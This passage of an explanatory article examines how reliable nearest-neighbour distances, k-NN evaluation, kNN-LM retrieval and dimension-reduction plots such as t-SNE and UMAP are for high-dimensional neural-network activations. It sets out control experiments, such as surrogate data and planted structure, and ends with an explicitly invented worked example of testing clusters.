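Galesso and colleagues trained versions of a convolutional network, ConvNeXt, and a transformer with different numbers of coordinates. Both networks normally have 384. ConvNeXt did better with fewer, while the transformer did best with 384. ConvNeXt also improved when it kept all 384 coordinates but computed them in three separate groups.

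Galesso and colleagues conclude that the curse of dimensionality harms k-NN, but not catastrophically. The experiment can't isolate the effect of dimension, because a network trained with fewer coordinates also learns different features. However, two networks with 384 coordinates responded in opposite ways, so the ambient dimension alone is a poor predictor of performance.

### Classifying images by their neighbours

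Researchers also use k-NN to test networks that learned without labels. They freeze the network, store the vectors of labelled training images and classify each new image by a vote among its nearest neighbours. They compare the results with those of a linear classifier trained on vectors from the same frozen network.

Oquab and colleagues published these ImageNet accuracies for DINOv2 in 2023:

| DINOv2 model | Coordinates | k-NN accuracy | Linear classifier accuracy |
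|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 384 | 79.0% | 81.1% |
| Base | 768 | 82.1% | 84.5% |
| Large | 1,024 | 83.5% | 86.3% |
| Giant | 1,536 | 83.5% | 86.5% |

Guessing would be right 0.1% of the time, so the neighbours carry a great deal of information about the class. Accuracy did not fall as the number of coordinates quadrupled, but the gap between k-NN and the linear classifier grew from 2.1 to 3.0 points. Larger models may add more irrelevant directions, which would widen the gap because a linear classifier can learn to ignore them and k-NN cannot. The models also differ in size, so this is only one possible explanation.

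Details of the test can affect a gap this small. *Growing to See* (2026) describes a typical version, in which each neighbour's vote is proportional to the exponential of its cosine similarity divided by 0.07. A neighbour with a similarity of 0.8 has about four times the vote of one with 0.7. The researchers try four values of k between 10 and 200 and report the highest accuracy on the validation images, which slightly favours k-NN. But their linear classifier also receives the average vector of the image's patches, which k-NN doesn't use.

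### Language models that look up similar contexts

In 2020 Khandelwal and colleagues used nearest neighbours to improve a language model's predictions. Their kNN-LM stores an activation vector for every position in a body of text, together with the token that came next. To predict a new token, it finds the 1,024 stored contexts nearest to the current one. Each votes for the token that followed it, with a weight that falls exponentially with squared distance. The final prediction mixes these votes with the model's own probabilities:

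$$p(y) = \lambda\,p_{\text{kNN}}(y) + (1-\lambda)\,p_{\text{LM}}(y).$$

This reduced perplexity on Wikipedia text from 18.65 to 16.12, using 103 million stored contexts of 1,024 coordinates each and λ = 0.25. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. In another test, a model trained on 100 million tokens and given three billion stored contexts reached a perplexity of 13.73, compared with 15.17 for a model trained on all three billion tokens.

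Later studies found that the benefit was uneven. In 2023 Wang and colleagues showed that adding the neighbours made predictions worse for most tokens in the Wikipedia test, but the average improved because a minority of tokens became much easier to predict. They found no improvement in the quality of longer generated text. Geng, Zhao and Rush reported in 2024 that retrieval helped with tasks that depend on recalling or matching patterns, such as judging sentiment, but not with reasoning that combines several facts. The models often failed at this reasoning even when retrieval was perfect.

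In a 2023 study of why kNN-LM works, Xu, Alon and Neubig found that an approximate search, which returns some wrong neighbours, gave better predictions than an exact search. Good predictions therefore don't require every retrieved context to be a true nearest neighbour.

### Stable labels and unstable neighbours

The same is true of classification, because many different neighbours can supply the same label. For example, the earlier cloud with 4,096 independent coordinates of variance 1 had two groups, dogs and cars, with centres 13.5 units apart. With 1,000 points in each group, about 47 of a dog's 50 nearest neighbours are also dogs.

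The dog's nearest neighbour is typically about 87.7 units away, and the second nearest is only about 0.3 units farther. Adding independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to each coordinate of the dog's vector typically changes the difference between those two distances by about 0.2 units. We estimate that, counting all the other candidates too, the noise changes which neighbour is nearest in more than a quarter of cases.

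The noise will almost certainly not change the majority label, because it would have to replace more than 20 of the dogs among the 50 neighbours with cars. It moves the vector by about 12.8 units, almost the distance between the two centres, but only about 0.2 units along the line that joins them. The rest of the movement is in directions that don't systematically affect whether a neighbour is a dog or a car.

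Training can produce this arrangement in real networks. Papyan, Han and Donoho found in 2020 that if training continues after a classifier labels all its training images correctly, the vectors in each class keep moving closer to their average. Neighbours then almost always share a label, but their order within the class depends only on the small differences that remain.

DINOv2's accuracy is stronger evidence than that of a network trained on the test's own labels, because DINOv2's training objective doesn't use those labels. ImageNet's classes include more than 100 dog breeds, so the neighbours must reflect much finer differences than those between dogs and cars. But the labels can't show which of two beagle photographs is more similar to a third. Classification accuracy therefore doesn't test this finer ordering, which an analyst relies on when interpreting an activation's single nearest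 neighbour.

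## Does reducing the dimension first help, and which controls expose false structure?

Reducing the dimension helps when it removes variation that hides the structure of interest, but fewer coordinates do not by themselves make neighbours or clusters more reliable. Researchers often compress activation vectors with random projection, PCA, UMAP or t-SNE before analysing them. These methods change distances in different ways, and with any of them an analyst needs control experiments to tell whether the resulting groups are real.

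### Random projection

Random projection multiplies each vector by a random matrix with m rows, reducing 4,096 coordinates to m. If the entries are independent Gaussians with variance 1/m, squared distances stay the same on average, and the typical relative error of a distance is about 1/√(2m).

The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma guarantees that N points can be mapped into m dimensions with every pairwise distance kept within a chosen error, if m is large enough. The m required grows with log N and doesn't depend on the original number of dimensions. *The specious art of single-cell genomics* (Chari and Pachter, 2023) gives 1,842 dimensions for 10,000 points and an error of at most 20%. The 20% limit applies even to the most distorted of the roughly 50 million pairs, and a typical distance would change by less than 2%.

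Random projection saves computation, but it preserves the concentration of distances along with the distances themselves, so it can't make neighbours that were already hard to tell apart easier to distinguish. In the earlier cloud with 4,096 independent coordinates, projecting to 1,842 dimensions raises the relative spread of distances from 1.1% to 2.0%, but the added spread is random error. A point's second neighbour was only about 0.3% farther away than its first, so an error of nearly 2% scrambles their order. If the cloud contains two groups 13.5 units apart, a random member of a point's own group is closer than a random member of the other group 79% of the time before projection and only 67% afterwards.

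### When PCA helps and when it harms

PCA keeps the perpendicular directions with the most variance and discards the rest. For the same two groups, with 1,000 points in each, the variance is about 47 along the line joining the group means and 1 in every other direction, so the first component lies close to that line. Keeping this component alone raises the 79% to almost 100%, although it retains only about 1% of the total variance.

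PCA can also discard the information of interest. Suppose a layer has two neurons. The first encodes the length of a text, with values spread evenly between −10 and 10. The second is 0.5 for texts about dogs and −0.5 for texts about cars. With 500 texts on each subject, a text's nearest neighbour is typically 0.02 units away, while every text on the other subject is at least 1 unit away, so nearest neighbours share a subject. Keeping only the first principal component retains 99% of the variance but removes the subject information, and about half of the texts then have a nearest neighbour on the other subject.

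The share of variance retained is therefore a poor guide to whether PCA kept the right directions. In their review *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025) warn that the PCA step can alter later results, especially if it discards much of the variance.

Comparing neighbour lists before and after PCA also doesn't show whether the reduction helped. Chari and Pachter found that reducing gene-activity data to 50 components replaced many of each cell's neighbours, and they treated this as distortion. But a successful reduction of the two-group cloud would also replace most neighbours, because noise had determined which members of each point's group were closest to it.

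### How t-SNE and UMAP use neighbours

t-SNE and UMAP are mainly used to draw high-dimensional data in a plane. t-SNE converts the distances $D_{ij}$ from point i into weights,

$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp(-D_{ij}^2/2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k\ne i}\exp(-D_{ik}^2/2\sigma_i^2)},$$

and chooses each width $\sigma_i$ so that every point has the same effective number of neighbours, called the perplexity. It then moves the points around the plane until their closeness there matches the weights as well as possible. UMAP starts from a graph of nearest neighbours and, as de Bodt and colleagues explain, attracts neighbours more strongly, which makes clusters look more compact.

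Adding the same constant to every squared distance multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor, so the weights don't change. This helps in high dimensions, where independent noise adds almost the same amount to every squared distance. It helps explain why t-SNE could show the noisy circle in 50 dimensions that Damrich and colleagues could not detect from Euclidean distances. But differences in how much the noise adds to each distance don't cancel, and if they have changed which points are neighbours, the plot will contain those errors.

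The cancellation also removes information about how far apart clusters are. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) measures separation with the silhouette score, which is near 0 when clusters are barely separated and near 1 when they are far apart relative to their width. The paper proves that any clustered data set has "impostors", which are other data sets with arbitrarily low positive scores and exactly the same set of possible t-SNE plots. The impostor they built from 2,638 cells kept the order of every cell's neighbours.

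Real groups can have a low silhouette score. The two groups in the 4,096-dimensional cloud hardly overlap along the line between their means, but their silhouette score is only about 0.01. A plot that showed them as two widely separated clusters would have the right number of groups but exaggerate the distance between them.

When distances are nearly equal, small changes to them can also transform the plot. Bergam and colleagues changed the squared distances among 200 equidistant points by about 1% and got very different plots. They chose these changes deliberately, so random noise would usually alter the plot less. In another test, they added a point at the mean of two high-dimensional Gaussian groups, and the clusters in the plot disappeared. The added point was a hub, like other central points in high dimensions.

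### Splits in continuous data

*Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods* (Liu, Ma and Zhong, 2024) describes two ways neighbour-embedding plots create false boundaries. t-SNE was run on 500 points from two overlapping Gaussian groups that were already two-dimensional. At a perplexity of 50, it pushed points in the overlap towards one group or the other, and at a perplexity of 5 it broke the data into many small fragments.

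To find the cause, Liu and colleagues held the existing plot fixed and moved one new input steadily from the centre of one group to the centre of the other. Its best position in the plot jumped instead of moving smoothly. The same problem affected activations from an image classifier, where images whose class was ambiguous to the network appeared inside well-separated clusters. They developed scores that flag points near such jumps, and they recommend raising the perplexity until the fragments largely disappear.

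t-SNE plots are also a poor guide to density, because the method adjusts $\sigma_i$ to give points in dense and sparse regions the same effective number of neighbours. *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* lists loss of density variation and false paths between groups among the known artefacts.

### The dispute over two-dimensional plots

The best measurements of these distortions come from biology. Chari and Pachter compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours in the full data with its 30 nearest in a t-SNE or UMAP plot. The average dissimilarity between the two sets was above 0.7, which corresponds to fewer than 14 shared neighbours. They conclude that such plots are counter-productive even for exploring data.

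In *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024) replied that the plots lose individual neighbours but keep groups. In their tests, fewer than 40% of a cell's ten nearest neighbours in the full data remained among its ten nearest in the plot. Yet a vote among neighbours in the plot predicted the cell type with over 90% accuracy, compared with less than 62% for a two-dimensional PCA plot. Many of the cell-type labels came from earlier clustering, which might have favoured the plots, so they also simulated data with known types and reached the same conclusion.

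Glielmo and colleagues' information imbalance can distinguish slightly displaced neighbours from random ones. It is based on the rank, in the full data, of each point's nearest neighbour in the plot. The imbalance is the average of these ranks multiplied by 2/N, where N is the number of points. An average rank of 50 among 10,000 points gives an imbalance of 0.01, close to the ideal of 0, even though the plot may have preserved none of the ten original neighbours. Random neighbours would give about 1.

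Lause and colleagues also found higher silhouette scores in the plots than in the full data, and attribute this to the curse of dimensionality affecting distances in the full data. They may be right, but the theorem about impostors means that a high score in a plot isn't enough to tell how strongly the groups are separated in the original data.

Both sides agree that analysts shouldn't use two-dimensional plots for quantitative work. de Bodt and colleagues also advise against clustering the points in them. They consider clustering UMAP output with five to ten dimensions promising, but say it needs more validation. Their example shows why researchers like two-dimensional plots. For 485,900 Wikipedia paragraphs, each represented by 768 coordinates from a language model, t-SNE and UMAP showed recognisable topics such as video games and mathematics, whereas the first two principal components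 accounted for only 6.6% of the variance and showed little useful structure.

### Comparing with data that have no groups

Surrogate data share some properties of the real data but lack the structure in question. A Gaussian sample with the same mean and covariance has the same participation ratio and is stretched in the same directions, but its distribution has a single density peak. The analyst repeats the whole procedure, including any compression, on many such samples. If it finds as many clusters in them as in the real data, the covariance is enough to explain the finding.

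*Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (Abrahao, 2026) used this control on language models. Abrahao averaged the activations that preceded each token in the vocabulary, grouped the averages with k-means, and measured how much tighter the clusters were than random groupings. With the full vocabulary, the ratios were between 703 and 865. Gaussian samples with the same covariance reached 458 to 769, so high ratios alone are not strong evidence of learned categories.

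Abrahao notes that this comparison is strict, because real groups stretch the covariance and the Gaussian sample has the same stretched covariance. For example, two equal groups centred at −3 and 3 on a line, each with standard deviation 1, have a total variance of 10. Splitting them with k-means removes 90% of the variance, but splitting a single Gaussian with the same variance removes 64%. The density halfway between the centres distinguishes the two cases much better. It is about 2% of the peak density for the two groups, whereas the single Gaussian peaks there.

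A result can differ from the Gaussian one even when the data has no separate groups. For example, points spread evenly around a ring are not Gaussian, but k-means will divide them into as many clusters as the analyst requests.

An analyst can also build a surrogate by shuffling each coordinate separately across data points, as Radovanović and colleagues did in their study of hubs. If clusters still appear, the distributions of individual coordinates can produce them, perhaps because one oversized coordinate takes two different values. If the clusters disappear, they depended on relationships between coordinates. That is weak evidence for groups, because shuffling also usually raises the participation ratio and so can destroy the neighbour structure of any correlated cloud.

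### Do the neighbours and clusters recur?

An analyst can check whether clusters are an accident of sampling by splitting the data randomly into halves and clustering each half separately. The analyst then gives each point in the second half the label of its nearest neighbour in the first, and uses the adjusted Rand index to measure how well these labels match the second half's own clusters. Restarting the algorithm on the same data is an easier test to pass, because it varies only the starting point. Abrahao's clusters had an average index of 0.76 across restarts.

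Clusters can recur without being separate groups. For example, k-means set to find two clusters will cut an elongated Gaussian cloud across its longest axis nearly every time.

Bootstrap samples can reveal unstable plots, but they need care because drawing with replacement produces duplicates at distance zero. In *A Perturbation-Driven Framework for Sensitivity Analysis of Dimensionality Reduction* (2026), distances varied substantially more between bootstrap samples with UMAP than with t-SNE, although the two methods had similar average scores for preserving neighbours.

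Removing points is a poor test of individual neighbours, because the distances between the remaining points don't change. A better test is to change something the analyst considers irrelevant, such as the wording of each text, then record new activations and measure the share of neighbours that recur (the neighbourhood overlap).

Another control is to vary the sample size N and the number of neighbours k. Increasing N while k stays fixed shrinks the neighbourhoods, so a change in the clusters could come from the extra data or from the smaller scale. Raising k in proportion to N keeps the typical radius about the same and isolates the effect of the extra data. A group that appears at only one setting is probably an artefact or a feature of that scale.

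### Repeated words and untrained networks

Clusters can pass all these tests and still reflect something trivial, such as which passages end in the same word. Osman and colleagues showed that repeated words strongly affect dimension estimates. The remedy for both problems is to match the data on final words and their frequencies.

Abrahao gives an example of what happens without such matching. A detector of unfamiliar documents, based on distances to cluster centres, scored between 0.91 and 0.97, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But it had distances for only about 500 common tokens and gave the rest a default value, so it was mainly counting uncommon tokens. When Abrahao scored only the common tokens, performance fell to between 0.36 and 0.45.

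An untrained network with the same architecture shows which groups come from the inputs and the architecture alone. In OLMo-2, a language model with published training checkpoints, Abrahao found that differences between categories accounted for 0.2% of the variance before training and about 11% at the end of the main training stage. The comparison favours the trained network because Abrahao defined the categories by clustering that network's final activations. Using parts of speech instead gave a similar trajectory, which makes the result more convincing.

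Untrained networks can produce clusters too, as Doimo found in ResNet152, so the analyst should check whether those clusters contain the same inputs as the trained network's. *Neural Language Models are not Born Equal to Fit Brain Data* (2022) adds a simpler baseline that gives each word one vector regardless of context. Groups that also appear with this baseline can form without the network processing context.

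### Planting a known structure

An analyst can test whether a method detects a certain kind of structure by planting that structure in the data. Damrich and colleagues did this with their noisy circle, so they knew that a method that missed the loop had failed. For clustering, an analyst can shift some of the points in a Gaussian surrogate to form a group and vary the group's size and separation.

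Surrogate data with a planted structure should have the same covariance as the real activations, because almost any method can find a group in clean, low-dimensional data. Finding the planted structure shows only that the method can find similar structures. A method that recovers compact groups may still split a continuous ring into false groups.

### A worked case: 12 groups in 10,000 activations

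This example and its results are invented. An analyst gives a language model 10,000 Wikipedia passages and records the 4,096-coordinate activation vector of each passage's last token at a middle layer. Density-peak clustering on the full vectors, with k = 16 and Z = 1.6, returns 12 groups. A UMAP plot also shows 12 islands, but it doesn't independently confirm the groups because UMAP uses much the same neighbour lists.

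The analyst starts with the final words, and uses the matched passages for all later controls:

| Control | Outcome that supports the groups | Outcome that undermines them | Invented result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New set of 10,000 passages, at most five per final word | The groups remain | The groups disappear | 8 remain; the other 4 were passages ending in "the", "of", a comma or a full stop |
| 99 Gaussian samples with the same mean and covariance | Far fewer groups | About as many groups | Never more than 2 |
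| Shuffled coordinates | No separate groups | Several groups still appear | 1 cluster containing everything |
| 50 random splits into halves | The same groups in both halves | Different groups in each half | 6 of the 8 recur in at least 45 splits |
| 2,500 to 10,000 passages, k from 8 to 64 | The groups persist over most settings | The groups appear at only one setting | All 6 persist, but the 2 smallest vanish at 2,500 passages |
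| Untrained network, same passages | No matching groups | The same groups | 1 of the 6 also appears: lists of sports results |
| Groups planted in Gaussian samples | The method recovers them and adds few others | The method misses them or adds many others | It finds 19 of 20 groups of 500 passages, but only 4 of 20 groups of 50 |

These outcomes count against the finding in different ways. If the Gaussian samples had typically produced a dozen groups, the number of clusters would not have been evidence of separate groups, however often the clusters recurred. The four groups that shared a final word are real features of the activations, but not evidence that the model sorts passages by topic. The sports results also form a real group, but the analyst can't attribute it to training because the untrained network produces it too.

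That leaves five groups that the analyst can attribute to training. Five is a minimum, because the method usually missed groups of 50 passages in the planting test. The two groups that did not recur may also be real but too small to detect in half the data, which the analyst could check by collecting more passages of those kinds. To find out whether the five groups correspond to topics, the analyst would still have to read the passages or compare the groups with topic labels not used in the clustering.
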